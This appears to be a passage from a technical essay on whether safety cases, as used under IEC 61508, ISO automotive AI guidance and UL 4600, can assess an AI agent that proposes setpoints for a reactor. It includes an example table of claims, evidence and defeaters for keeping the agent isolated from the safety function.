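A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 already lets developers use one to show that they have met the standard's requirements. The more radical proposal would let the argument replace some of those requirements, and perhaps the fixed levels too, when the prescribed methods don't suit learned software.

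Its supporters can point to road vehicles, where fixed lists of software techniques also fit learned perception poorly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* covers the evidence needed for an assurance argument about the whole system, including data quality, architecture and testing. Such an argument can give credit for a strong limit around a weak component, which would be overlooked if the component were assessed alone.

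For the reactor, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the safety function | Cable inspection, firewall rules and attempted connections | A shared login or a forgotten link |
| No permitted sequence of setpoints causes a demand | Simulation with warm water, scale and sensor errors | A reaction that the simulator leaves out |
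| The permissive blocks every other setpoint | A complete test of its logic and data on hardware failures | Somebody bypasses it after a false refusal |
| Operators can run the reactor without the agent | Regular shifts with the agent disconnected | A crew that has never practised |

The last column is the most useful because the team has to look for reasons its own argument might fail. Without it, a safety case can become a document written to justify a decision managers have already made. Two assessors may also accept different arguments, whereas with a fixed failure target they can at least see the same shortfall. The 2019 draft of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that requires a safety case, warns in its preface that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

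A safety case still needs numbers. Anyone who claims that the agent itself causes no more than one demand in ten years has to support that figure, which is difficult for the reasons given in the previous section. The safety case is more convincing when it relies on limits that hold even if the agent proposes the worst permitted value.

A safety case is therefore a good way to assess an agent outside the safety function, but a weak justification for putting one inside it. Kindermann suggests similar discipline for uses below SIL 1, where some people would prefer light regulation. He wants developers to show managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works, rather than feed in some data and accept the system because it behaves well. On the reactor, the team would also have to re-examine every claim in the safety case that relied on test results from an old model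 version.
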